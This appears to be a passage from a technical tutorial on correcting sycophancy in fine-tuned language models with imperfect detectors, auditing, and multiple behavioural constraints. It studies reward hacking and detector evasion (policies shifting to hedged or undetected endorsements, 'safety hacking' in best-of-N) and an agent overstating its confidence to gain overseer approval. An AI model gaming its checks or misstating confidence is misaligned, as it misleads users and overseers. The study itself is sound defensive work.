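In the running example, the base model agrees 30% of the time and the trained policy 46%. Let s be 0.8 and f be 0.1. The base model's measured rate is then 0.8 × 30% + 0.1 × 70%, or 31%, and the trained policy's is 42%. A tilt of η = 0.49 brings the measured rate back to 31%, and a developer who trusts the detector stops there:

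| Response | Base model | Trained policy | Measured rate restored | True rate restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, flagged | 24.0% | 36.9% | 27.1% | 17.1% |
| Agrees, missed | 6.0% | 9.2% | 11.0% | 12.9% |
| Does not agree, flagged | 7.0% | 5.4% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Does not agree, not flagged | 63.0% | 48.5% | 58.0% | 67.5% |
| Measured agreement | 31.0% | 42.3% | 31.0% | 19.6% |
| True agreement | 30.0% | 46.2% | 38.1% | 30.0% |

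True agreement has fallen only halfway back, to 38%. Missed cases now make up 29% of agreeing responses, up from 20%, because the tilt lowers the probability of responses the detector catches and the rescaling raises the probability of all the others.

### Why the measured rate gets there first

The tilt reduces the share of flagged responses among both agreeing and other responses, so s and f fall and the measured rate is no longer a fair guide to the true rate. In the policy with the restored measured rate, the detector catches 71% of agreeing responses and wrongly flags 6.4% of the others. With these values, a true rate of 30% would give a measured rate below 31%, so the policy must agree more often than the base model does to reach 31%.

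The same argument shows that matching the measured rate always under-corrects with an imperfect detector that flags agreement more often than non-agreement. This assumes that training raised agreement and that, before the correction, the detector has the same s and f on the base and trained policies.

The textbook correction for a noisy measurement does not reveal the problem. It solves the equation for the measured rate to get

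true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for model judges. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* because it remains unbiased when the true rate differs between the human-labeled sample and the test sample. It requires s and f to be the same in both samples, which Lee and colleagues think is reasonable because evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt throughout. But tilting the model against that judge changes s and f. With the old values, the formula converts 31% into exactly 30%, so the developer gets false confirmation that the correction worked.

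Errors cause this problem only if the detector repeats them on the same responses. If its errors were instead random each time it processed a text, reinforcement learning would give agreeing responses 0.8 of the penalty on average and other responses 0.1. This is equivalent to a tilt against A itself with weight 0.7η, so the measured rate would return to 31% exactly when the true rate returned to 30%. But a classifier labels the same text the same way every time, and querying a model judge repeatedly removes only the random part of its error.

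### The repair and its floor

A developer who knows s and f for the trained policy can choose η to bring the true rate to its target. The tilt has to halve the true odds, so the fraction in the formula must equal 1/2. This gives exp(−η) = 1/3, or η = ln 3, compared with ln 2 for a perfect detector. The measured rate is then about 20%, as in the last column of the table, so the right target for the measured rate is 20%, not 31%.

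The repair penalizes wrongly flagged responses more heavily. A wrongly flagged correction falls to 0.46 times its trained probability, whereas with a perfect detector it would rise to 1.3 times. The divergence from the trained policy is 0.116 nats instead of 0.054. The detector also misses 43% of the remaining agreement, so it is a poor monitor for the corrected model.

Even an infinite η cannot push true agreement below 16%. It removes every flagged response and brings the measured rate to zero, but 16% of the unflagged responses still agree. The odds of agreement at this floor are the trained odds times (1 − s)/(1 − f), so a developer can calculate before training whether the detector is accurate enough to enforce a given limit.

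Real detectors can be worse than this one. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of problems caused by chatbots' long-term memory, checked its sycophancy judge against 50 human labels. The judge had 81% recall, 83% precision and 78% accuracy. These figures imply 25 hits, 6 misses, 5 false alarms and 14 correct passes, and so a false-positive rate of 26%. With those error rates, restoring the measured rate in the example would leave true agreement at 41%. Fifty labels also give only a rough estimate of s, with a 95% interval of about 64% to 91%.

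This uncertainty makes the repair less effective but still useful. With η = ln 3, true agreement ends at 33% if s is really 0.7 and at 27% if s is 0.9.

### Errors that follow the reward

In practice, a detector is likely to miss some kinds of endorsement more often than others. In the four-response example, preference training made brief endorsements rarer and long ones much more common. If the detector catches every brief endorsement but only 70% of the long ones, its sensitivity is still 80% on the base model but 73% on the trained policy, whose endorsements are mostly long. The measured rate then rises only from 31% to 39%, and bringing it back to 31% leaves true agreement at 41%.

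If the detector missed all the long endorsements, measured agreement would fall from 17% to 10% during preference training while true agreement rose from 30% to 46%. The developer would think the behavior had improved and set the penalty to zero.

Filtering responses and then selecting among them by reward is especially vulnerable to detector errors. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) divides the responses that pass a learned safety check into safe ones and unsafe ones that the check missed, and uses "safety hacking" to mean returning one of the unsafe ones. In the example with evenly spread errors, 16% of the drafts that pass the detector agree with the user, so a system that returns a random passing draft fails 16% of the time. With the same detector accuracy, a system that returns the highest-reward draft fails 50% of the time with four passing drafts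 and 97% with twenty, if the drafts that agree with the user score highest.

### Errors that follow style

Judges disagree most about responses that neither endorse nor correct a user's claim. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek labeled 6.67% of Phi-3.5 Mini's responses sycophantic, while GPT-4o-mini labeled 35.30% of the same responses sycophantic. The paper attributes part of GPT-4o-mini's higher rate to a labeling artifact. It suggests that hedged answers may explain some of the remaining gap, since one judge may pass any answer that avoids endorsement while another expects a refutation, but it did not independently resolve the disputed cases. The model would meet a fixed limit of 10% according to DeepSeek but far exceed it according to GPT-4o-mini. The judges largely agreed on how the rate changed when the researchers steered the model, so their disagreement affects a limit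 set relative to the base model less than it affects a fixed one.

When the detector catches some phrasings more often than others, a tilt also changes the model's style. Suppose that two-thirds of endorsements are blunt and one-third hedged, and that the detector catches 95% of the blunt ones and 50% of the hedged ones. Its overall sensitivity is again 80%. After the repair with η = ln 3, true agreement falls to 30%, but nearly half of the remaining endorsements are hedged, which makes them hard for users to recognize.

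False alarms have a similar effect on good responses. If the detector flags warmth as agreement, the penalty makes corrections colder. Learned scores easily pick up such superficial cues. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to score apologies highly, and *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites evidence that reward models favor long responses and heavy formatting. In the tests by Chittepu and colleagues, the judge that merged helpfulness and harmlessness into one general quality also made errors that correlated with quality.

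### Errors that follow the prompt

An average sensitivity can also conceal prompts on which the detector barely works. Suppose half of the prompts state the false belief openly and half only imply it. On both halves the base model agrees 30% of the time and the trained policy 46%. The detector has the same false-positive rate of 10% throughout, but its sensitivity is 90% for stated beliefs and 50% for implied ones. The developer restores the measured rate separately on each half:

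| Type of prompt | Sensitivity | True agreement after correction | Lowest rate any tilt can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated belief | 90% | 36% | 9% |
| Implied belief | 50% | 43% | 32% |

For implied beliefs, even the floor is above the 30% limit. No penalty on this detector can undo the effect of preference training there, so the developer needs a better detector before the choice of η matters.

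Gaikwad shows that when feedback is biased on only a subset of cases, tilting toward a learned score moves weight onto that subset whenever the score tends to be higher there. For example, when a developer filters prompt-response pairs, prompts with undetected agreement are kept more often than prompts with detected agreement. Rescaling within each prompt also prevents this shift but does not correct the verdicts.

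### An error in the base rate

The limit in the no-increase constraint is an estimate. With one response to each of 1,000 prompts, a base rate of 30% has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the estimate is 3 points too high, the developer allows 3 points too much agreement, just as an error in a population total carries over into a weighted survey.

The error is larger if the detector's false-positive rate differs between the two models. Base models often ramble and may repeat the user's claim without endorsing it. If the false-positive rate is 20% on the base model and 10% on the trained policy, the base model's measured rate is 38% instead of 31%. Tilting the trained policy to a measured rate of 38% leaves true agreement at 43%, so the correction removes only a fifth of the increase.

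Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind. He had two judge models grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions with known answers. He measured each judge's quality by s − f, with s and f here defined for correct answers rather than agreement. This value is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but it was 13 points behind in the raw verdicts. Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula with one set of error rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

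On mathematics questions, the judges' quality did not differ significantly between the two models, and the models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 6 to 9 points. So passing a check for equal error rates is not enough to justify using one set of rates for both models.

A base model and its trained successor have more in common than Gemma and Qwen, so the judge's errors may differ less between them. But the no-increase constraint compares the two models, and preference training changes the stylistic features that cause judge errors. Collecting human labels for both models is therefore safer.

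### Graded scores

Many detectors return a score, which a developer can use directly in the tilt. If the scores are calibrated on the trained policy, then 70% of the responses with a score of 0.7, for example, truly agree. On a single prompt, tilting against the score preserves this calibration, because it doesn't change the proportions among responses with the same score. The average score therefore still equals the true rate of agreement.

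In the main example, 87.3% of the trained policy's flagged responses agree, as do 16% of its unflagged ones. If the developer replaces the flags with scores of 0.873 and 0.16 and limits the average score to 30%, the projection produces the repaired policy in the last column of the table. Calibrating the scores requires only a sample of human-labeled responses from the trained policy, without separate estimates of s and f. However, the calibration has to hold on each prompt. A score that is too low on implied beliefs and too high on stated ones may be correct on average and still fail under a tilt.

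Raw ratings are rarely calibrated. In PersistBench, the judge's graded score matched the human score exactly in 54% of cases and came within one point in 84%. As with severity, a model can also meet a limit on its average rating by giving fewer responses at one level and more at another. A hedged endorsement should therefore count half as much as a full one only if it does half the harm.

*FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, found that its two judges' scores agreed with the human consensus more closely (0.75 and 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) than individual annotators agreed with one another (0.60). On a separate test set, the judges' agreement with humans fell to between 0.63 and 0.68. These results suggest that graded judges are usable for measurement, but no one had optimized the responses against the judge.

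### A stability theorem and its catch

Huang and colleagues prove a bound on how far errors in a learned score can push a policy past its limit. Draw two responses to the same prompt from the base model and compare the learned difference in score with the true difference. Let ε² be the average squared error in this comparison. If π̂ is the policy that satisfies a limit on the learned score, relative to the base model, then its true average exceeds the limit by at most

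(ε/√2) · ( 1 + √( E_base[ (π̂/π_base)² ] ) )

The result holds with the same probability as the accuracy assumption. It also assumes that some policy stays strictly within the learned limit and that the truly optimal policy meets that limit. An error that adds the same amount to every response to a prompt has no effect, because it cancels in the comparison.

In the short version of their theorem, Huang and colleagues state only that the violation is of order ε. The full version includes the second factor, which grows as the policy moves away from the base model. This factor is needed because ε measures accuracy on the base model's responses, while the violation depends on accuracy on the optimized policy's responses.

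In the earlier case, preference training raises agreement from 1% to 60%. If the detector never reports agreement, it is correct on 99% of the base model's responses but wrong on 60% of the trained policy's. The theorem allows a violation of up to 70 percentage points here, and the actual violation is 59.

For the detector with s = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the bound is at least 72 points, but the actual violation is 8 points. The theorem is therefore too loose to certify an ordinary yes-or-no detector. In practice, it implies that a developer should either keep the policy close to the base model or measure the detector's accuracy on the optimized policy.

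### Over-optimization

Researchers first studied this problem for rewards. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how a policy's true reward changes as training raises an imperfect reward score. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), they found that the gap between the two grows predictably with optimization. Typically, both rise at first, and then the true reward falls while the score keeps rising.

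Later work has shown that this curve is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select among responses. Depending on the conditions, true quality may improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The paper's simplest example is a score that exceeds the true reward by a constant. Optimizing this score does no harm because it still ranks every response correctly. A constant error cancels out of a no-increase constraint, but it does matter for a fixed limit. For example, a detector that adds 5 percentage points to every rate turns a 30% limit into a 25% one.

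*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on medical questions with a grading rubric as the reward and tested them on a separate benchmark. The benchmark score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. In the legal-reasoning run of *Better Call Reward* (2026), the true reward never improved. It fluctuated around zero while the learned reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 evaluations.

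A penalty on a detector is a reward with the opposite sign, so the same thing can happen to it. Learned limits can also be too loose or too strict. In the navigation tasks of *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), one method stayed within the limit it had learned, but its true cost exceeded the real limit. Another learned costs that were far too high, so it lost performance by being more cautious than safety required.

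A no-increase constraint usually applies less pressure than an open-ended reward, because the penalty weight λ stops growing once the measured rate reaches the limit. If the limit is near or below the lowest rate the detector can report, λ keeps rising and this advantage is lost. Training a network against a detector can also push the model past the ideal tilt and teach it to produce failures that the detector misses.

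### Auditing the corrected policy

The most reliable remedy is to have people label new responses from the corrected policy, because the detector's error rates on them differ from its error rates on responses from the base or trained policy.

Suppose the developer has restored the measured rate to 31%, and true agreement is 38%. Raters label 200 responses, each to a different prompt. The estimate has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. The developer can make it more precise by adding the detector's verdicts on a much larger sample, using a method called PPI++ that Fiedler tested:

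estimate = human rate on the labeled sample + w × (detector's rate on the large sample − detector's rate on the labeled sample)

If the raters find agreement in 38% of the labeled responses, and the detector flags 30% of the labeled responses but 31% of the large sample, the labeled sample probably contains slightly too little agreement. With the best weight w, about 0.71, the estimate rises to 38.7% and its standard error falls to 2.5 points. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen formula with old error rates, this method uses labels from the policy under test. When the detector is uninformative, w shrinks toward zero and the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone.

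In Fiedler's biology test, only PPI++ identified the better model with confidence, though it overstated the difference at 13 to 15 points. He recommends reporting s, f and s − f for each model with confidence intervals. If these values look bad, he recommends weakening the claim rather than switching to the estimator with the most favorable result.

Using human labels only to estimate s and f may not be worth the effort, because labeling test responses directly can give a more precise estimate of the behavior's rate. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods and found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for estimating s and f to be the more precise method. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier. A detector with s = 0.8 and f = 0.1 also falls slightly short of their criterion when the true rate is 30%.

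A measured rate of zero is the least informative result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge for customer-transaction agents. The judge recognized only about a fifth of known failure patterns, and in one batch it reported no failures. The paper points out that no formula can bound the true rate in that situation without independent human labels. A developer faces the same situation after tilting very strongly against a detector.

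Most of the labels should go to responses that the detector did not flag. In the example, 69% of the corrected policy's responses are unflagged, and the developer is more uncertain about them, so about 140 of the 200 labels belong there. Agreement between two judges is no reason to skip a response. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) used two model judges to grade AI tutors, and its authors reviewed all 530 disputed responses and labeled 520 sycophantic. They also checked 100 responses on which the judges agreed, and changed 10 from a pass to sycophancy. The judges mostly erred by missing sycophancy, so averaging their grades would not have removed the bias.

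If the developer suspects that feedback is biased on a particular kind of prompt, concentrating labels there can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose that, in Gaikwad's simplified model, feedback is biased on 5% of prompts and each label on those prompts has only a 60% chance of pointing the right way. Reducing the expected loss to a tenth then takes about 115 labels from the affected prompts. Finding that many means looking through about 2,300 prompts, but a developer who can recognize the affected ones has to label only those 115 instead of all 2,300.

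Human labels are noisy too. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o matched the majority label of three annotators on 81.5% of 300 responses, while the annotators agreed with one another only 75.2% of the time. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found the same pattern and offers an explanation. If a model judge is right 93% of the time and each rater 84%, and their errors are independent, the judge will agree with a rater 79% of the time and two raters will agree with each other 73% of the time. A majority of three such raters would also be right 93% of the time, so three raters per response are a sensible minimum. They should not see the detector's output or know which model wrote the response.

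The base model needs its own audit because the constraint compares the two models' rates. With 200 labels for each model, the difference has a standard error of about 3.4 points, even with PPI++. That is enough to detect an excess of 8 points but not one of 3. About 1,000 labels for each model would reduce the standard error to 1.5 points.

### Margins and retraining

A developer can also set the limit lower than necessary. The main example needs a margin of 11 points, from 31% to 20%, and the right size depends heavily on the detector. The measured target would be 27% with s = 0.9 and 12% with s = 0.7. A round number chosen for caution, such as 2 points, would be far too small.

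Statistical safety margins protect against an unlucky sample, but not against a flawed measure of cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the policy to meet the limit on average cost with high probability, instead of only requiring the estimated average to meet it. The high percentile that Chittepu and colleagues use for the penalty weight gives similar protection. But both methods take their costs from a learned model, and if that model misses a type of failure, a larger sample only makes the developer more confident in an incorrect estimate.

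Retraining the detector addresses the cause of the measurement errors. The audit supplies the most useful training examples, which are failures the detector missed in the corrected policy's responses. If retraining raises s from 0.8 to 0.9 on the trained policy, the floor in the main example falls from 16% to 9%. The developer still has to correct for the remaining errors, because restoring the measured rate would leave true agreement at 36%. Each new detector also requires a new η and another audit, with labels that were not used to train it.

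Evidence from reward models suggests that this process helps less each time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that retraining on updated human feedback slows over-optimization, but with diminishing gains. It also cites experiments in which reward models that reason before scoring beat simpler ones on validation data, but lost much of that advantage, and often fell behind, once a policy was trained against them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the reward model continuously, using the policy's internal activations to track how the policy changes. This may catch new failures sooner, but the detector then changes during training, so a developer needs a fixed set of human-labeled responses to distinguish changes in the model from changes in the detector.

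## Enforcing several constraints at once

Limiting agreement also changes the rate of every behavior that tends to accompany it. If the developer wants to keep one of those behaviors, such as a warm tone, it needs a constraint of its own. Suppose the trained policy answers false-belief prompts as follows:

| | Warm | Not warm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 30% | 15% | 45% |
| Does not agree | 20% | 35% | 55% |
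| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Two-thirds of the agreeing responses are warm, compared with 36% of the others. Limiting agreement to 30% of responses therefore has the unintended effect of lowering the share of warm responses from 50% to 45.5%.

### One weight for each behavior

With several constraints, the Lagrangian contains one price for each. If g₁ to g_m are the measured behaviors, the same derivation as before gives

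π_η(y) = π_trained(y) · exp( −η₁g₁(y) − … − η_m g_m(y) ) / Z_η

An upper limit has a weight of zero or more, which acts as a penalty, while a lower limit has a weight of zero or less, which acts as a bonus. An exact target can need a weight of either sign.

Here the developer wants 30% agreement and 50% warmth:

| Policy | Agreement weight | Warmth weight | Agreement | Warmth | Divergence (nats) |
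|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 0 | 0 | 45% | 50% | 0 |
| Agreement limited | 0.65 | 0 | 30% | 45.5% | 0.047 |
| Agreement limited, warmth held | 0.71 | −0.20 | 30% | 50% | 0.052 |

The bonus for warmth favors many agreeing responses, so the penalty on agreement has to rise from 0.65 to 0.71. Keeping the model warm adds little divergence. But part of the restored warmth comes from the remaining agreeing responses, 71% of which are now warm, up from 67%. A developer who wants warmer corrections should instead set a target for warmth among the non-agreeing responses.

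### The covariance rule

How much does each weight move each rate? Differentiating the tilted average of g_i with respect to η_j gives

change in average g_i per unit of η_j = −Cov(g_i, g_j)

The covariance is the average of the product g_i · g_j minus the product of the two averages, both under the current policy. Under the trained policy, 30% of responses are both warm and agreeing. If the two behaviors were independent, the figure would be 0.45 × 0.50, or 22.5%, so the covariance is 0.075. The full covariance matrix, with the variances on the diagonal, is

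| | Agreement | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.2475 | 0.075 |
| Warmth | 0.075 | 0.25 |

Raising the agreement penalty by 0.1 therefore lowers agreement by about 2.5 percentage points and warmth by 0.75 points. The matrix is symmetric, so raising a penalty on warmth by 0.1 would also lower agreement by 0.75 points. If two behaviors have negative covariance, penalizing one makes the other more common.

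The developer can also use the matrix in reverse, to estimate the weights that produce a desired change. Lowering agreement by 15 points and leaving warmth alone requires

0.2475 η_A + 0.075 η_W = 0.15

0.075 η_A + 0.25 η_W = 0

The solution is η_A = 0.67 and η_W = −0.20, close to the exact 0.71 and −0.20. The small error arises because the covariances change as the policy moves. Newton's method recalculates them at the new weights and solves again until the rates match. *Entropy-Guided Multiplicative Updates* (Qiu, 2025) gives a version with safeguards against overshooting, designed for investment portfolios that must match several characteristics at once. Building the matrix takes the most computation in each step, but the roughly two million multiplications needed for 20,000 scored responses and ten behaviors are trivial compared with the computation needed to generate the responses.

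Qiu also shows that the inverse of the covariance matrix gives the sensitivity of the weights to the targets. In the example, tightening the agreement limit from 30% to 29% adds about 0.05 to the agreement penalty and 0.01 to the warmth bonus.

When the constraints apply to averages over many prompts, the relevant matrix is the average of the covariances within each prompt, as in the dual function that Huang and colleagues derive. In reward units, they also divide it by β. A correlation in the pooled data can be misleading. Suppose that on half of the prompts, 80% of responses agree and 80% are warm, independently of each other, and that on the other half both rates are 20%. Agreement and warmth have a correlation of 0.36 across all responses, but penalizing agreement would not change warmth, because on any single prompt the agreeing responses are no warmer than the others. Detecting this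 requires several responses to each prompt.

### Penalties fitted separately

A developer might try to avoid the joint calculation by finding each penalty alone and adding them up. Suppose the developer considers the model too gushing as well as too agreeable, and wants at most 30% agreement and 40% warmth. Agreement alone needs a weight of 0.65 and warmth alone needs 0.41. Using both together overshoots, because each penalty already does part of the other's work:

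| Method | Agreement weight | Warmth weight | Agreement | Warmth | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit each alone, add the penalties | 0.65 | 0.41 | 27.5% | 35.7% | 0.083 |
| Fit agreement, then warmth | 0.65 | 0.22 | 28.6% | 40% | 0.062 |
| Fit warmth, then agreement | 0.52 | 0.41 | 30% | 36.5% | 0.065 |
| Fit both together | 0.57 | 0.24 | 30% | 40% | 0.054 |

All four policies meet both limits, so they would all pass a test of the two rates. The first moves the model 50% farther than necessary. Fitting the penalties in sequence is better, but the result depends on the order. Qiu raises the same objection to adjusting portfolios one characteristic at a time.

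With a negative covariance, or with one upper and one lower limit on positively related behaviors, fitting each weight separately makes the more dangerous error of leaving a constraint unmet. In the earlier task of holding warmth at 50%, fitting warmth alone gives a weight of zero because the trained policy is already at 50%. The developer would therefore add no warmth bonus, and warmth would fall to 45.5%.

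### Cycling through exact targets

Sequential fitting does reach the right answer for exact targets if the developer keeps going. Iterative proportional fitting, the algorithm behind raking, adjusts the policy to one target, then to the next, and returns to the start after the last. With targets of 30% agreement and 50% warmth, it proceeds as follows:

| Adjustment | Agrees, warm | Agrees, not warm | Warm only | Neither | Agreement | Warmth |
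|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Agreement | 20.0% | 10.0% | 25.5% | 44.5% | 30.0% | 45.5% |
| Warmth | 22.0% | 9.2% | 28.0% | 40.8% | 31.2% | 50.0% |
| Agreement | 21.2% | 8.8% | 28.5% | 41.5% | 30.0% | 49.7% |
| Warmth | 21.3% | 8.8% | 28.7% | 41.2% | 30.1% | 50.0% |
| Limit | 21.3% | 8.7% | 28.7% | 41.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

The first agreement adjustment multiplies the agreeing cells by 0.667 and the others by 1.273. The warmth adjustment then multiplies the warm cells by 1.1 and the rest by 0.917. This shifts agreement by only 1.2 points, and the next round shifts it by 0.1.

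Csiszar proved that this cycle converges to the closest policy for any finite number of exact targets on averages, provided that some policy meets them all using only responses the starting policy can produce. Each adjustment is a projection, so by the Pythagorean equality, the divergence of the closest policy from the current one falls by exactly the size of the step. In the example, it falls from 0.0517 nats to 0.0045 and then to 0.0003. Because this divergence starts finite and cannot fall below zero, the steps must shrink toward zero, and a policy that no adjustment changes meets every target. Each step also multiplies the probabilities by a tilt, so the result is a combined tilt of the starting policy, which is the form of the closest policy.

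Convergence is slower when the behaviors are more strongly correlated. With two targets, each full cycle near the solution multiplies the remaining error by the squared correlation, which is 0.075 here. With a correlation of 0.95, the factor would be 0.90, and reducing the error to a tenth would take about 22 cycles. Newton's method avoids this slowdown because it uses the covariance directly.

### Dykstra's correction for upper limits

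The table of four methods shows why plain cycling can fail for upper limits. After the developer fits the agreement penalty and then the warmth penalty, agreement is 28.6% and warmth is 40%. Both limits hold, so another cycle changes nothing. But the agreement penalty is still 0.65, the value required before the warmth penalty was added. An ordinary projection only changes a policy that breaks a limit, so it can't reduce an earlier penalty that has become larger than necessary.

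Dykstra (1985), in *An Iterative Procedure for Obtaining I-Projections onto the Intersection of Convex Sets*, solved this problem. Before returning to a constraint, the procedure removes the adjustment it made for that constraint in the previous cycle. It then projects again from there. On the example:

1. Fit agreement, which gives a weight of 0.647.
2. Fit warmth, which gives a weight of 0.223.
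3. Remove the agreement penalty. Agreement rises to 43.3%, and bringing it back to 30% now takes only 0.579.
4. Remove the warmth penalty and refit it, which gives 0.241.
5. Repeat. The weights settle at 0.573 and 0.242.

Bhattacharya (2006) explains in *An Iterative Procedure for General Probability Measures to Obtain I-Projections onto Intersections* that this amounts to minimizing the dual function over one weight at a time while holding the others fixed. A penalty can then fall as well as rise, but never below zero. For exact targets, removing the old adjustment doesn't change the next projection, so the simpler cycle is enough. Benamou, Carlier and colleagues (2014) draw the same distinction in *Iterative Bregman Projections for Regularized Transportation Problems* for problems of moving goods or probability between locations at the lowest cost.

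Bhattacharya gives an example in which plain cycling keeps a penalty whose weight should be zero. A number x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the averages of both x and x² must be at least 0.7. Since x² is never larger than x in this range, the requirement on x² guarantees the one on x. The correct density is therefore proportional to exp(3.932x²), with no weight on x. Plain cycling that starts with x gives exp(2.672x + 1.943x²) instead, because no later step removes the weight of 2.672 that the first step puts on x.

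Dykstra's procedure also needs the constraints to be compatible. *Probabilistic classification from possibilistic data* (2026) applies it to bounds on class probabilities and states that convergence is guaranteed if some distribution satisfies every constraint and gives each outcome a positive probability.

A developer who has scored samples can skip the cycling and minimize the dual function over all the penalties at once. Huang and colleagues do this by gradient descent, resetting any negative penalty to zero. If the developer instead updates the penalties during training, each constraint has its own penalty, which rises or falls according to that constraint's excess. In the convergence theorem of Li and colleagues, the step sizes are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of constraints, so they are half as large with four constraints as with one.

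### Adding a limit to a corrected model

The same problem arises when a developer corrects a model for one behavior, releases it, and decides months later to limit another. Does the second correction have to start from the original trained policy?

Csiszar proved that, when the targets are exact, projecting the corrected policy onto the full set of constraints gives the same result as projecting the original policy. Khalifa and colleagues use this to argue that a developer can add constraints incrementally, and they expect the network already trained for the old constraints to be a better starting point for the new training. They also write that the old weights can be "directly reused" as part of the new set, but this is true only if the developer treats them as initial values, because the new constraint usually changes them. In the warmth example, the agreement weight rises from 0.65 to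 0.71.

For upper limits, the shortcut can fail even in theory. If the developer first limits agreement to 30% and later adds the 40% limit on warmth, the closest complying policy to the released model has 28.6% agreement. It is 0.062 nats from the original model, compared with 0.054 for the policy found by starting over. The gap is modest here but can grow over many corrections. A developer who keeps the original model and its scored responses can recalculate all the weights each time.

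### Limits that become active or inactive

Suppose the developer requires at least 48% warmth. The trained policy meets this requirement at 50%, but the agreement penalty lowers warmth to 45.5%, so the developer must add a warmth bonus. A developer should therefore include every limit that matters in the calculation, even those the trained policy already meets. The calculation will set any unnecessary weights to zero.

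One constraint can also make the penalty for another unnecessary. The trained policy exceeds a 46% cap on warmth, so enforcing that cap alone requires a penalty. But limiting agreement to 30% also lowers warmth to 45.5%, so the penalty on warmth drops to zero.

### Redundant constraints

If two constraints measure the same thing, the closest policy is still unique, but more than one set of weights produces it. For example, if a developer lists the same agreement limit twice, weights of 0.65 and 0 give the same policy as weights of 0.325 and 0.325. The same thing happens less obviously when categories cover every possibility. If each response corrects the user, evades the issue or endorses the belief, the three scores always sum to one. Adding the same number to all three weights then multiplies every probability by the same factor, which rescaling cancels, so the policy doesn't change.

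Huang and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if no combination of the scores depends on the prompt alone. If one does, the covariance matrix has no inverse and Newton's method fails. Dropping one of the redundant scores or fixing its weight at zero solves the problem.

Nearly redundant constraints cause more trouble, because the calculation still returns an answer. Suppose two agreement detectors each flag 45% of the trained policy's responses. Both flag the same 44%, and each flags another 1% that the other does not. They flag 30% and 32% of the base model's responses, and the developer asks the corrected policy to match both figures exactly. The first detector gets a penalty of 1.25 and the second a bonus of 0.63. The correction therefore rewards responses that the second detector flags and the first does not, raising their share from 1% to 2.4%. One detector is probably wrong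 about these responses, so the correction gives the policy an incentive to exploit small disagreements between the detectors.

Treating the two figures as upper limits avoids this. A penalty of 0.65 on the first detector lowers the second detector's rate to 30.6%, which is already below its 32% limit, so the second detector's weight is zero. The developer could also average the two detectors' scores and limit the average.

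### Impossible and nearly impossible combinations

No tilt of the trained policy can achieve certain combinations of rates. For example, if every warm response agreed with the user, the warmth rate could never exceed the agreement rate, so no tilt could combine 50% warmth with 30% agreement. Iterative proportional fitting would not converge in this case. It would end up alternating between a policy whose responses are both warm and agreeing 30% of the time and one whose responses are both warm and agreeing 50% of the time, while the weights grew without bound.

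In general, each response has a list of scores, such as (1, 0) for agreement without warmth. The achievable combinations of rates are the weighted averages of the lists that occur, as Qiu shows for exact targets. All four pairs of scores occur in the warmth example, so every pair of rates strictly between 0% and 100% is achievable. If every warm response also agreed, only (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) would occur, and the warmth rate couldn't exceed the agreement rate.

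No-increase constraints never conflict with one another, because the base model meets all of them. Conflicts appear when the developer adds a fixed ceiling, demands an improvement on the base model, or tries to keep a benefit that preference training introduced. The usual theory requires slightly more than compatibility. Huang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both assume that a single policy can meet every limit with room to spare.

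Checking the constraints in pairs is not enough. If a developer wants at least 40% each of corrections, evasions and endorsements, any two of these requirements are compatible, but all three add up to 120%.

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, find a less obvious conflict of this kind. They consider an AI agent that states its confidence before acting and needs approval from an overseer who relies on that statement. They prove that when some tasks are beyond what the agent can reliably do, it cannot be maximally helpful, perfectly calibrated and fully autonomous at once, though any two are possible. An agent that gives up autonomy asks for permission when it is unsure. One that gives up helpfulness takes only safe actions. One that gives up calibration overstates its confidence, which Lovén and colleagues call the "autonomous-sycophant mode".

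The overstatement follows from the combined reward. Suppose an approved action earns the agent w_A, the chance of approval equals its stated confidence r, and it loses w_C(r − p)² for misstating its true chance of success p. The agent then maximizes w_A · r − w_C(r − p)², so it reports r = p + w_A/(2w_C). If w_A is a fifth of w_C, the agent overstates its chance of success by 10 percentage points. Experiments with best-of-N selection in three families of open models confirmed the predicted overstatement. The result rules out only reaching all three exact maxima at once, so a developer can still combine moderate requirements on all three.

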